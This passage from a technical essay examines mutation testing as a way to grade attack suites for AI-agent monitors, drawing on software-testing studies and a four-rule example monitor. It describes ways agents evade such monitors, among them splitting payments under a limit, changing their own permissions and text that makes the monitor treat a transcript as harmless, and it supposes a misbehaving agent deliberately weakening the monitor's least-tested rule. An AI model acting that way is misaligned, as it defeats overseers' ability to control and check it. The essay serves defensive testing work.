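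Newer studies of tests written by language models support parts of both positions. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, running two of the models both with and without reasoning. The number of tests was almost unrelated to the mutation score. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found somewhat lower scores for suites with more tests (r = −0.31).

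When Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for each of the 13 model settings, the score correlated strongly with the share of bugs detected (r = 0.86), though 13 data points are not many. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.83 when they cut every suite to three, five or ten tests, but it was weak among suites from the same model. The score might therefore help a team choose which model should write its tests, but it would do little to rank two suites by the same model.

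Zhao and colleagues suggest that suite size mattered less because each model wrote a suite for one method, and methods that needed more tests tended to get longer suites. In the earlier studies, researchers drew a set number of tests from a pool for a whole program, so a larger draw covered more of the program.

The strong correlation comes from tests that models wrote after reading the corrected code. Testers could not apply mutation analysis to tests written from the buggy version, because a suite has to pass on the unmutated code before they can score it. A model that writes attacks by reading a monitor's current rules is similar to one that writes tests from buggy code. If the payment limit is already wrong, the model may treat it as intended, and the mutation score will not reveal the mistake.

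### Choosing tests by mutants, by coverage or at random

Chen and colleagues added tests to each suite until it met a goal, rather than until it reached a fixed size. For each of the 231 faults, they picked developers' tests in random order, kept only those that killed a mutant no earlier test had killed, and stopped when the suite killed every mutant the available tests could kill. They built other suites in the same way but kept only tests that increased code coverage. They repeated each procedure 100 times per fault and calculated how often a random suite of equal size would have detected the fault.

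Selecting tests by coverage and selecting them by mutants both beat random selection. While there was still code to cover, coverage did at least as well as mutants. But a suite soon covers everything it can, and after that coverage is no help in choosing the next test. Continuing with mutants then worked better than starting a second round of coverage. The best strategy at every stage was to choose by coverage first and then by mutants.

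Mutants were also a better guide than coverage for making a suite smaller. Most suites could still detect the fault when the researchers kept only enough tests to kill the same mutants, but many could not when the researchers kept only enough to preserve coverage.

The same order makes sense for an attack suite, since coverage takes little work to measure. A team would first check that at least one attack sets off each rule, then use mutants to find where the attacks are too crude. The twelve transcripts in the four-rule example already set off every rule, so more attacks chosen only to set off rules would add little.

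### Which kills reveal a fault

A mutant is most useful if the tests that kill it also detect real faults. Chen and colleagues measure this with what they call probabilistic coupling. For a given mutant and fault, it is the fraction of the tests killing the mutant that also detect the fault. This fraction estimates the chance that a test written for the mutant will also reveal the fault. It ranges from 0, when none of those tests detect the fault, to 1, or perfect coupling, when all of them do.

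Suppose an update to the four-rule monitor introduces a real fault, and the monitor now misses any deletion of fewer than five backup files. The team has four tests to choose from, and only the one that deletes a single file detects the fault.

| Mutant of the correct monitor | Tests that kill it | Coupling to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flags backup deletions only from two files upwards | Delete 1 file | 1/1 = 1 |
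| Flags backup deletions only above ten files | Delete 1 file, delete 7 files | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Has no backup rule | Delete 1 file, delete 7 files, delete 300 files | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Has a payment limit of $5,000 | Pay $3,000 | 0/1 = 0 |

A suite that deletes one file and then 300 files kills the first three mutants, and a suite that deletes seven files and pays $3,000 kills the last three. The suites are the same size and both score 0.75, but only the one with the single-file deletion detects the fault. A suite must include that deletion to score 1.00, because nothing else kills the first mutant. Papadakis and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which scores were a weak guide overall but the highest-scoring suites did better.

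For each fault, Chen and colleagues look only at the most strongly coupled mutant. The payment mutant doesn't help find the backup fault, but it may help find another, so averaging over all mutants would understate how useful the set is. Across the 231 Java faults, the strongest mutant's coupling was close to the actual chance that a suite that killed every mutant would detect the fault.

Nobody can calculate the coupling for an unknown fault, so coupling can't make the score useful for prediction. It is more useful after an incident, when a team that has just fixed a monitor can check whether any of its mutants was strongly coupled to the fault. If none was, the team needs a new mutation operator as well as a new test. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) instead uses coupling to locate faults in a program, assuming that strongly coupled mutants are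 close to them.

### Mutants in code review at Google

Google shows its developers individual surviving mutants but does not compute a mutation score. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) explains that a score for the company's two billion lines of code would take too much computation, and that developers could not act on it anyway.

When a developer submits a change for review, the system makes at most one mutant for each changed line that the tests already run, then runs the tests on each mutant. It shows some of the surviving mutants as comments beside the code, with a limit of seven per changed file. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and the developer can click "Not useful".

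At first, developers judged 85 percent of the reported mutants to be unproductive, meaning they were equivalent or a test for them would not improve the suite. One such mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect the change only by checking a detail that no user of the program relies on, and it would then fail whenever someone had good reason to adjust that detail. Google used the feedback to filter out classes of such mutants, and the productive share rose from 15 to 89 percent. *Prioritizing Mutants to Guide Mutation Testing* (Kaufman, Featherman and colleagues, 2022) uses machine learning to rank mutants by how likely each is to lead to a useful test.

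A companion study, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), examines the effect on developers. It covers 14.7 million mutants from about six years and compares projects that used mutants with projects that saw only coverage. The more often mutants had appeared in a file, the more test code developers changed when they next edited it (a rank correlation of 0.9). Files with only coverage reports showed no such increase. New mutants also survived less often in files where developers had seen many before (a correlation of −0.50), so developers seem to have improved their tests in general, beyond killing the mutants they were shown.

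Projects chose whether to take part, so teams that cared more about testing may have been more likely to join. The researchers found that neither larger code changes nor a push for coverage explained the results. But a falling survival rate is only evidence about mutants, and a team could get better at killing them without catching more bugs.

Petrović and colleagues collected 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google developers had recently fixed. For each bug, they generated mutants in the lines the fix had changed, both before and after the fix. They counted a mutant as coupled to the bug if it survived the old tests and only the tests that exposed the bug killed it. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70 percent. In these cases, a surviving mutant in the faulty code could have shown a developer that a test was missing before the bug got through.

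The figure does not mean that mutants would have prevented 70 percent of the bugs. The experiment generated several mutants per line, whereas the working system shows developers at most one. This difference probably matters little, because in more than 90 percent of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. A bigger uncertainty is what developers would have done with the mutant. The tests that killed it came from people who already knew about the bug. Someone who saw only the mutant might have killed it with a test that missed the bug, just as a tester who deletes seven backup files kills a mutant without noticing that the monitor misses smaller deletions.

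The other 459 bugs had no coupled mutant. The researchers examined 50 of them and found that stronger or additional operators could have helped in 27 cases. For the other 23, they saw no obvious operator that would help, for example because the mistake was in a configuration or a higher-level specification. A monitor with no rule against an agent changing its own permissions has a fault like those 23.

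### Survivors and scores in attack suites

None of these studies tested attacks on AI agents, so applying their results to attack suites takes some judgement. The lesson about size applies most directly, because the suites that Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared differed so much in size. Chen and colleagues object to building suites around a fixed number of tests, but they also compare each suite with a random one of equal size, a comparison the agent study lacks.

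Cost is a better basis for such a comparison than the number of tests, because one transcript can contain a single attack or ten, and an agent test may need several runs. A team could give two suites the same budget for model calls and staff time, and compare both with a random selection of existing attacks that costs the same. If a carefully designed suite does no better than the random selection, its design has added nothing that mutation analysis can measure.

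*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports kills per test because one of its suites has 4 tests and the other has 81. This makes the difference in size visible, but it tends to make small suites look better than they are, because the first few tests kill the easy mutants and each later test usually has fewer left to kill.

A total score also depends on how many mutants of each kind the tester makes. Suppose someone adds an operator to the four-rule example that raises the payment limit to each multiple of $1,000 from $9,000 to $50,000 in turn. This produces 42 new mutants, and the attack with an $8,000 payment kills them all. The score rises from 5/7 to 47/49, or 0.96, although the suite is the same and still has both gaps.

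Separate scores for each rule solve part of this problem. The backup rule's score of 1/2 is a clear warning, but the payment rule's 43/44 looks excellent even though the tests lack a $3,000 payment. Leaving out the 42 mutants is a better remedy, because any payment that kills the mutant with the $5,000 limit also kills every mutant with a higher one. Google's practice of making one mutant per line would be risky here if the mutant were chosen at random, since only one of the payment rule's 44 mutants survives. For rules with a numerical limit, testers should choose the smallest change that the company would care about. Raising the limit to $1,001 would probably be too small a change, because few companies would want a test for a payment of $1,000.50.

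The agent study also includes some easy mutants. Of the 1,010 that count under the criterion based on order and outcome, 145 remove an agent, remove a tool or rename one. The developer-style suite kills all 145, and without them its score would fall from 0.725 to about 0.68. Such faults break ordinary requests, so users would soon report them even if the tests missed them. A team worried about forbidden actions would learn more from a list of the survivors and a separate score for each type of fault or each scenario.

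Irrelevant mutants may be less of a problem for a small monitor than for the programs that Papadakis and colleagues studied. In a monitor with four rules and two mutants per rule, a quarter of the mutants concern whichever rule contains the next fault. In a gateway with several layers and hundreds of rules, that share would be far smaller, so the total score would be less informative about any one fault.

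Someone still has to decide whether each surviving mutant needs a new attack, is equivalent to the original, or isn't worth a test. At Google, a developer can usually dismiss a mutant in an odd detail safely because a bug there is unlikely to matter, but attackers look for details that defenders have ignored. Teams that test monitors should therefore be more cautious than Google about filtering out whole classes of mutants. They should also record why they dismissed a survivor so that they can reconsider it when the agent gains a new tool.

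## The view that attacks are too unlike planted faults

A planted fault is a change that a tester makes to a monitor, while an attack is an input that someone chooses because it might get past the unmodified monitor. Sceptics of mutation analysis think these are so different that a suite's score on planted faults is weak evidence of its value against attackers. Each of their four main objections has a reply, but the replies require testers to change which mutants they make or how they count them.

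### Attacks that already succeed

Suppose a red team finds two transcripts that the four-rule monitor does not flag. In one, the agent splits a large payment into several payments under $1,000. In the other, it changes its own permissions, which no rule covers. When the team adds both to the original twelve attacks, the block rate falls from 12/12 to 12/14, or 86 percent, but the mutation score stays at 5/7.

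The score cannot rise, because every mutant in the example is a copy of the monitor with a rule deleted or weakened, and such a change can only reduce the set of transcripts that the monitor flags. If the original misses an attack, all the weakened copies miss it too, so the verdicts match and the attack kills no mutants. A suite containing only such attacks would score 0/7, even though red teams value them most because each one reveals a hole in the system that the company is running.

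The usual procedure excludes attacks that already succeed against the original system, because a suite must pass on that system before it is scored. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an early method for mutating neural networks, likewise removes every test input that the original network gets wrong. In ordinary software the exclusion is often brief, because developers fix the bug and the test then passes, but it could last much longer for an attack that nobody knows how to block.

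Testers can answer this objection by making some mutants stricter than the original. Each strengthened mutant is a candidate repair.

| Strengthened mutant | What kills it | What the kill suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up each day's payments before applying the limit | The split payment | The repair would close a hole |
| Flags any change an agent makes to its own permissions | The permission change | The repair would close a hole |
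| Flags every outside email, with or without a file | A harmless email to a client | The repair would be too strict |

The original twelve attacks kill none of these mutants, because the monitor flags all twelve and so does a stricter copy. The two successful attacks kill one each, and the harmless email kills the third. In general, transcripts that the monitor flags can kill only weakened mutants, and those it lets through can kill only strengthened ones. It makes sense to report separate scores for the two kinds of mutant, since a suite can do well on one and badly on the other.

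This reply follows from the definition of a kill, but it has no published results behind it as a method, and it has some practical difficulties. A kill shows only that the verdict changed, so someone has to decide whether the new verdict is better. The daily total would catch the split payment, but it would also flag three ordinary $400 payments to suppliers. If engineers write each repair after seeing the attack, the attack is almost certain to kill it, which makes the score uninformative. They could avoid this by generating the stricter copies mechanically before seeing any attacks, for example by lowering every limit and adding a rule for every tool that has none.

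If the company adopts a repair, the repaired monitor becomes the new original. When a tester then deletes the new rule to make a mutant, the attack that prompted the repair kills that mutant, so the attack also counts towards the ordinary score.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

The missing rule about permissions is a fault of omission, because the engineers forgot a duty entirely. Mutation operators that edit existing rules have no rule to edit here.

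Sometimes the missing part is a connection rather than a rule. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring the company applies to its internal traffic. Testers could mutate every layer of any such system and still not learn that nobody had connected the monitor to some of the agents it was supposed to watch.

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, describe a similar limit in machine learning. Biased training data can lead to discriminatory decisions, but no single data point shows the bias, and no line of code contains the mistake. They regard this as a failure to meet a requirement that people took for granted. To find such failures, they recommend acceptance testing over mutation testing. Acceptance testing checks whether a finished system does what people need.

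A tester can still make some progress by deriving mutants from a specification or a list of threats that someone compiled without looking at the monitor. Suppose the list has eight threats and the monitor has rules for four. The tester deletes or weakens the four existing rules as before, then makes four strengthened mutants, each with one of the missing rules added. If the suite contains an attack for only one of the four missing rules, it scores 1/4 on the strengthened mutants, however well it does on the existing rules.

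Ticking off each threat for which the suite has an attack can overstate how thorough the suite is, although it would take less work than mutation analysis. A transcript in which the agent changes its permissions and then pays out $8,000 looks like a test for permission changes. But the payment rule already flags it, so adding a permission rule doesn't change the verdict, and the transcript doesn't kill that mutant. The suite needs a transcript in which the permission change is the only thing wrong.

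A mutant can change the monitor's connections by cutting off one source of traffic or adding a new one. To detect these mutants, tests have to enter the system at the same point as real traffic. If tests pass transcripts directly to the monitor, as they probably do in many suites, they bypass the connections and every mutant of this kind survives.

A list of threats can have omissions too, and an attack that nobody listed is not counted in the score, as happened with one of Hill's forgeries. But a list is easier to review than a monitor's code, and security staff can compare it with past incidents. Some systems avoid part of the problem by blocking everything they do not explicitly allow. In the workflows that Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested, a developer who forgets to list an agent-tool pair makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous. This approach works well for tools, but few companies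 could list every acceptable payment or email in advance.

### Averages and attackers who search

A mutation score is an average over mutants, but attackers keep trying until something works rather than sampling a monitor's faults at random, so a single unnoticed fault may be enough for them.

The average still carries some information. Suppose a monitor has n rules, and over a year each has a probability q of breaking in some update. Suppose also, generously, that the mutation score s equals the chance that the suite notices a broken rule. The expected number of unnoticed faults is then nq(1 − s), which falls as the score rises. The chance that there is at least one for an attacker to find is

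1 − (1 − q(1 − s))ⁿ,

if the faults are independent. With a score of 0.95 and a one-in-ten chance of each rule breaking, this is about 2 percent for a monitor with four rules and 63 percent for one with 200. A score that would be reassuring for a small monitor could thus be quite inadequate for a large gateway.

The calculation assumes that faults are accidental. If an insider or a misbehaving agent could edit the monitor, they might deliberately weaken the rule that the suite tests least thoroughly. The lowest score for any rule would then matter more than the average.

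An average can also hide a complete failure on one type of attack. Ma and colleagues had a different reason for changing the usual formula. A large set of test images nearly always contains at least one that a mutated network gets wrong, so almost every mutant dies and the ordinary score cannot distinguish good test sets from mediocre ones. They therefore count the classes in which the tests reveal a change:

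score = (sum over all mutants of the number of classes killed) / (number of mutants × number of classes).

A test kills a class of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns the test to that class and the mutant does not. A learned monitor might sort transcripts into five classes: harmless, fraud, data theft, credential theft and sabotage. A suite that kills every class except sabotage in each of 20 mutants kills 80 of the 100 pairs of mutant and class. It scores 0.80 without detecting any change in how the monitor handles sabotage.

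The natural remedy is to report a score for each class and give severe harms more weight. In the four-rule example, the twelve attacks score 1/2 on payments, 2/2 on file transfers, 1/2 on backups and 1/1 on credentials. If the company would suffer most from losing its backups, it might give that rule a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. The weighted score is then 7.5/13, or 0.58. Adding the attack that deletes a single backup file raises it to 0.96, while adding the $3,000 payment raises it only to 0.62. The unweighted score rises to 6/7 in either case, so it can't be used to decide which of the two to add first.

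The weights are a matter of judgement, and a team that chooses them after seeing the results can get almost any score it wants. A weighted score is also still an average. Even with a score of 0.96, the suite misses half of the payment mutants. When deciding whether to deploy a monitor, it would be safer to require a minimum score for every serious class, and to list the mutants that survive in each, than to set a threshold for the total.

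### Networks without rules to delete

Many monitors are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that an algorithm sets during training. A tester can change some of the weights, but it is hard to say what mistake the change represents.

Ma and colleagues made mutants of image classifiers in two ways. One was to alter the training data or the training program and then train a new network from each altered version. They duplicated, mislabelled, removed, reordered or added noise to the data, and changed the program by adding or removing parts of the network. The other was to edit a trained network directly, which takes much less computing time. They discarded any mutant that made too many errors on the test set, because a badly broken network is easy to detect. They stated that the mutation operators were meant to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes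 directly.

DeepCrime, which Humbatova and colleagues introduced in 2021, made mutation operators more like real mistakes. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), DeepCrime's 24 operators come from 793 real faults and change things such as the training data, the loss function and the training settings. Each mutant contains only one change, but real faults in the benchmarks can combine several.

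Panichella and Liem question whether much of this work is mutation analysis at all. They compare training to test-driven development, in which developers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. The training data is the test suite, the training algorithm is the programmer and the network is the program. Mislabeling training data therefore changes the tests rather than the program. Only editing a trained network clearly counts as mutation in the classical sense, and some of those edits are unrealistic, since a training framework would never suddenly duplicate a layer.

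They also argue that the two assumptions behind mutation analysis do not carry over easily:

- The competent programmer hypothesis requires a program that is close to correct. For a network it is unclear what "correct" means, as a perfect fit to the training data is a sign that the network has memorised it.
- The coupling effect requires a distinction between simple and complex faults. Changing one neuron may have a large effect or none, and training the same network twice on the same data can produce substantially different weights without any mutation.

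The point about training data seems weaker for an attack suite than for the cases it was first made about. A red team wants to grade its attacks, not the monitor's training data. It can mislabel some training examples, train a new monitor and run the same attacks on it. This changes the system but not the suite, as mutation analysis requires. The distinction between system and suite blurs if the company trains the monitor on the attack suite. The doubts about what counts as a small or realistic change apply fully to monitors.

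Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested realism directly. They collected 86 real faults in classifiers, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs, and made mutants of the corrected versions with DeepCrime and with a tool that edits trained networks. They trained each model five times. For every test input, they recorded how often the original network was right and the faulty or mutated one was wrong. If m is this frequency for a mutant and f is the frequency for the real fault, their two measures are

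coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m and similarity = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f),

with the sums taken over all test inputs. Suppose a mutant has frequencies of 1.0, 0.6 and 0 on three inputs, and the fault has 0.8, 0 and 1.0. The coupling is 0.8/1.6, or 0.50, and the similarity is 0.8/2.6, or 0.31. Coupling ignores inputs that reveal only the real fault, which is why it is higher.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Most of its operators had a median coupling above 0.50. The best reached about 0.60, while the best operator that edits a trained network reached about 0.50. Operators that removed, added or duplicated whole layers of a trained network did worst. A team that mutates a network should look at each operator's score separately and probably give little weight to the operators that change whole layers.

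The result only partly answers Panichella and Liem. No operator's median similarity exceeded about 0.25, so even the better mutants and the real faults mostly showed up on different inputs. Coupling was also lower for faults in training data. Such faults may matter more for monitors, since examples of harmful behaviour are easy to omit or mislabel. Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from retraining. Ahmed and colleagues trained both its mutants and the faulty networks from scratch, and networks from separate training runs tend to disagree on borderline inputs even when neither has a fault. The study also didn't include any language models, and its networks had between 3 and 29 layers.

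Computing time is a further obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues needed days of computing to make the DeepCrime mutants for some of these small systems, and they cite studies in which editing a trained network was about 61 and 150 times faster than retraining. Even with editing, there may be several mutants to test for every neuron. Lyons and Ghanbari saved 35 percent of the time by testing one mutant from each group of similar ones, with an average error of 2 percent in the score. Mutating similar neurons together saved 70 percent of the time, but the error was about 27 percent. Research on mutating weights continues, for example in *TensorMutation* (2026), but the computing time would be hard to justify for a monitor based on a large language model without better evidence that the mutants resemble real faults.

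### Changing what surrounds the model

A company that uses a language model as a monitor rarely edits the weights. It writes a prompt, sets a threshold, decides which transcripts the model reads and perhaps supplies some training examples. Engineers make ordinary mistakes in all of these steps, and testers can plant the same mistakes on purpose. This approach has some precedent, since *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) notes that some earlier mutation operators for neural networks changed training and experimental settings.

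Suppose the monitor is a language model that gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the company flags any transcript that scores 70 or more.

| Part | Example of a mutant | A test that could kill it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The sentence about backup files is missing | A deletion that the model flags only because of that sentence |
| Threshold | Flags start at 80 | An attack that scores between 70 and 79 |
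| Routing | The model never receives transcripts that contain only file operations | An attack that uses only files and enters through the router |
| Training data | The examples of credential theft are missing | A theft that the model recognises only because of those examples |

The threshold is the easiest part to mutate. Testers can record each transcript's score and work out the verdict for every threshold without running the model again. If the lowest score among the twelve attacks is 86, every mutant with a threshold from 71 to 86 survives, because the attacks are too obvious to reveal that the monitor has become less sensitive. A red team could fill the gap with subtler attacks that score just above 70.

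Lowering the threshold is also a simple way to make strengthened mutants. An attack that scores 64 gets past the original monitor but kills a copy with a threshold of 60. A harmless transcript that scores 66 kills the same copy, showing that the lower threshold would cause false alarms. If the scores vary from run to run, testers need repeated runs before they can trust either kill.

The effect of changing a prompt is less predictable. The model may flag the deletion of backups even without an instruction to do so, so removing that instruction would change nothing. In a layered monitor, changing one layer may have no effect because another layer determines the final result. Mutants of the training data still require retraining, although this takes less compute if the company has only trained a small classifier on top of a larger model.

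None of these mutants represents a weakness in the language model itself. Some attacks include text that causes the model to treat a transcript as harmless, and the prompt, threshold and routing may all be exactly as the engineers intended. To represent this kind of weakness, a tester could replace the whole model with another one. This change is large but realistic. Panichella and Liem point out that machine-learning teams usually improve a system by finding a better model, not by making small edits to the old one. An attack kills this mutant if either the current model or its proposed replacement misses it and the other catches it. The team would want to know about both kinds of attack before switching models.

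## Whether planted faults stand in for real ones

Removing a sentence from a monitor's prompt, or cutting off one of its sources of traffic, is a mistake that an engineer could really make. That makes such a mutant plausible, but a mutation score says something about real faults only if there is coupling, meaning that the tests that catch the planted faults would also catch the real ones. The coupling effect has come to cover two claims that need different evidence:

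- Tests that kill mutants with one change also kill nearly all mutants with several changes.
- Tests that kill mutants with one change also catch the faults that people actually make.

The first claim concerns only artificial faults, so researchers can check it on as many as they like. Checking the second takes far more work because researchers must build a collection of real faults, each with a test that reveals it.

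### When two faults occur together

An update to a monitor can easily break two rules at once. Tests that catch each fault alone could then miss the combination if one fault hides the other. This seems to be rare in ordinary programs. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) reports experiments by Lipton and colleagues, and later by Offutt (1992), in which tests that were good enough for single changes killed up to 99 percent of mutants with two changes and 99 percent of a sample with three.

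How Tai Wah explained this mathematically by treating a program as a chain of functions, each of which turns one of n possible values into another. Suppose one test catches every version of the program that has a single faulty function. Under these assumptions, only about 1 in n of the versions with several faulty functions would pass that test, and about 1 in n² would pass two such tests. If n is 1,000, that is one in a thousand and one in a million. Gopinath and colleagues consider the assumptions too restrictive, because all the functions must have the same possible inputs and outputs, and every wrong function must be equally likely. A sorting routine would then be as likely to become a random shuffle as to have a small bug.

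Their own argument needs only two steps, g and then h. Suppose a fault in g makes it pass on 15 instead of 12, and a test catches this because h turns 15 into a wrong final answer. If h then becomes faulty too, the second fault hides the first only if the faulty h happens to turn 15 into the correct final answer. There are nᵐ possible functions from m inputs to n outputs, and nᵐ⁻¹ of them give the required output for that one input. The chance that the test still works is therefore

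κ = 1 − nᵐ⁻¹/nᵐ = 1 − 1/n.

If the last step can return 1,000 different values, κ is 99.9 percent. Gopinath and colleagues find that the average rate of hiding stays at 1/n as the chain of functions grows longer, whereas Wah expected coupling to weaken.

The formula is much less reassuring for a monitor, which returns only two values, flag or no flag. With n = 2, a second fault would hide the first in half of all cases. In practice this should happen less often, because a faulty rule still gives the same verdict as the correct rule on most transcripts. In the four-rule monitor, two weakened rules can never hide each other, because if an attack gets through one rule that is too lax, making another rule laxer cannot bring the flag back.

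A weakened rule and a strengthened one can hide each other, though. Suppose an update makes the backup rule ignore small deletions and adds a rule that flags all deletions at night. A test that deletes one backup file at midnight still produces a flag, so it no longer reveals the weakened rule. Testers can reduce this risk by recording which rules fired as well as the verdict. With four rules, there are 16 possible combinations of fired rules instead of two possible verdicts, and the midnight test would show that the backup rule had not fired.

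The theory also leaves out faults that cannot be assigned to separate steps. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a function that should swap (1, 2) into (2, 1). An error in one position gives (1, 1) and an error in the other gives (2, 2), but both together give (1, 2), which is a different kind of failure. They treat such a combination as a new fault. Prompts probably produce many such faults, because a language model processes all its instructions together and the effect of losing one sentence can depend on whether another is still there.

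To check the theory, Gopinath and colleagues took 25 Java libraries and undid past changes in the current code, keeping the reversals that made at least one test fail. They then combined these reversals into 1,126 random pairs. About 99.9 percent of the tests that failed for the separate faults also failed for the pair. In a mathematics library, where they combined up to 64 reversals at a time, the figure was 99.0 percent. In one small library with at most ten pairs to test, however, the average number of failing tests fell from 4.8 to 1.6 when faults were combined. Two changes picked at random usually affect different parts of a program, so the faults in these experiments probably had few chances to interact. Faults would have more chances to interact in an update that rewrites several related rules at once.

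### How real faults differ from mutants in form

The second claim is harder to accept because real faults do not always look like mutants. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, using 397 bugs from Java programs. They started from the corrected code and searched for a chain of mutations that would turn it back into the buggy code. They judged that programmers do write nearly correct programs, but that common mutation operators cannot reliably recreate the bugs, mainly because these operators do not add method calls or blocks of code.

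Earlier studies disagreed about how simple real faults are. Stein and colleagues report that one manual study classed about 20 percent of bugs as simple and another about 85 percent. A survey of more than 4,000 projects found that most bug fixes changed more than a typical mutation operator does. Stein and colleagues argue that the survey overstated the difference, partly because about 40 percent of issues labeled as bugs are really requests for improvements or other changes.

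The lack of operators that make harmful additions matters for a monitor. The most natural such addition is an exemption, such as a line that skips all checks for one department's agents. The two operators in the four-rule example delete and weaken rules, so they could produce a similar effect only by accident. An operator that adds an exemption to each rule would be easy to write and worth including even if nobody had yet made that mistake.

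Still, a mutant can stand in for a real fault that looks different from it. For example, a missing rule looks quite different from an exemption that covers every agent, but exactly the same attacks reveal both.

### Coupling to 357 real faults

Early studies of the coupling between mutants and real faults were small. One compared mutants with 38 real faults in a single C program of 5,905 lines and found that mutation scores closely matched the detection of real faults. Another repeated the study with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) was much larger, with 357 faults and 230,000 mutants in five Java programs.

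They began with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They dropped a fix if the old code no longer compiled, if no test revealed the fault, or if they could not separate the fix from other changes. For each remaining fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test. The first suite passed on the faulty program, and the second had a new or improved test that revealed the fault, much as developers add a test when they fix a bug. If mutants are good stand-ins for real faults, that test should also kill at least one mutant that the first suite missed. It did for 73 percent of the faults.

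Part of that result comes from coverage, because a test that runs new code is likely to kill some mutants there whatever else it does. The extra test increased coverage in 222 of the 480 pairs, and it killed new mutants in 94 percent of those, 28 on average. In the other 258 pairs, it killed new mutants in only 59 percent, two on average. The 59 percent figure is more relevant to an attack suite that already sets off every rule. If monitors behave like these programs, a new attack that reveals a real fault might leave such a suite's mutation score unchanged about four times in ten.

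Just and colleagues examined the 95 faults without a coupled mutant. A stronger version of an existing operator, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, would have helped with 25 of them. Seven needed a new operator, such as one that skips a step in a series of calls. No obvious operator could represent the remaining 63. The paper rounds the first two groups together to 10 percent of all faults and the last to 17 percent. The right-hand column below gives invented counterparts in a monitor.

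| Fault with no suitable operator | Number | Possible counterpart in a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 37 | Judging each tool call alone when the harm lies in the sequence |
| Extra code that should not be there | 7 | An exemption for one department's agents |
| Call to a similar but wrong method | 5 | Looking up who owns a file instead of who may read it |
| Failure to use a check that exists elsewhere | 4 | One rule skips the shared check for renamed files |
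| Numerical error | 4 | A payment total that overflows and becomes negative |
| Broken assumption about a library | 3 | Mixed-case names sent to a matching tool that expects lower case |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | A typing error in one entry of a list of blocked accounts |

More than half of the 63 faults were wrong algorithms, which developers fixed by redesigning or rewriting the code. Surviving mutants are therefore unlikely to point a red team to flaws in a monitor's basic approach.

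Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and compared those that detected a fault with those that did not. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, with coverage held equal. This supports the link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults, subject to the later dispute over suite size.

### Mutating the program before or after the repair

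Just and colleagues made their mutants from the repaired program, so their coupling figures may overstate how well mutants represent faults that testers have not yet found. If a company repairs its monitor by adding a missing rule, deleting that rule recreates the original fault exactly, and a study of the repaired monitor would record perfect coupling. Testers could not have made that mutant before the repair, when a warning would have been useful, because the rule did not exist yet.

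The reverse is true of an unwanted exemption. The repaired monitor no longer has the exemption, so an operator that deletes or weakens rules cannot recreate the fault. But testers who worked on the faulty monitor could have made a stricter mutant by deleting the exemption, and an attack that used the exemption would have killed that mutant. A coupling study of monitors should therefore mutate both versions, as Petrović and colleagues did with bugs at Google, to test whether a mutant of the repaired version can represent the fault and whether mutation analysis of the faulty version could have led someone to find it.

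### Three meanings of "coupled"

In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad (2023) later applied a stricter standard to individual mutants. They produced 32,002 mutants for 144 faults in the same five Java programs. They call a mutant strongly coupled if every test that reveals the real fault also fails on the mutant, for the same reasons, and no other test fails. Of the mutants, 9.92 percent were strongly coupled, and 74 of the 144 faults, or about 51 percent, had at least one such mutant.

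This does not contradict the 73 percent that Just and colleagues found. They asked only whether the revealing test killed some mutant that the rest of the suite had missed, while Gay and Salahirad asked whether the mutant and the fault were indistinguishable to the whole suite. A third definition, in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, is looser for individual mutants. A mutant counts as coupled if at least one test both kills it and reveals the fault. Wang and colleagues also measure how much the two sets of tests overlap:

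overlap = (tests that catch both) / √(tests that kill the mutant × tests that reveal the fault).

The earlier example of a monitor that misses deletions of fewer than five backup files shows how much the definitions can differ. In the available tests, an agent deletes 1, 7 or 300 backup files or pays $3,000, and only the test that deletes one file reveals the fault.

| Mutant | Tests that kill it | Just and colleagues | Gay and Salahirad | Wang and colleagues | Overlap |
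|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags backup deletions only from two files upwards | Delete 1 | Coupled | Strong | Coupled | 1 |
| Flags backup deletions only above ten files | Delete 1, delete 7 | Not coupled | Strong, but other tests fail too | Coupled | 0.71 |
| Has no backup rule | Delete 1, delete 7, delete 300 | Not coupled | Strong, but other tests fail too | Coupled | 0.58 |
| Has a payment limit of $5,000 | Pay $3,000 | Not coupled | No substitution | Not coupled | 0 |

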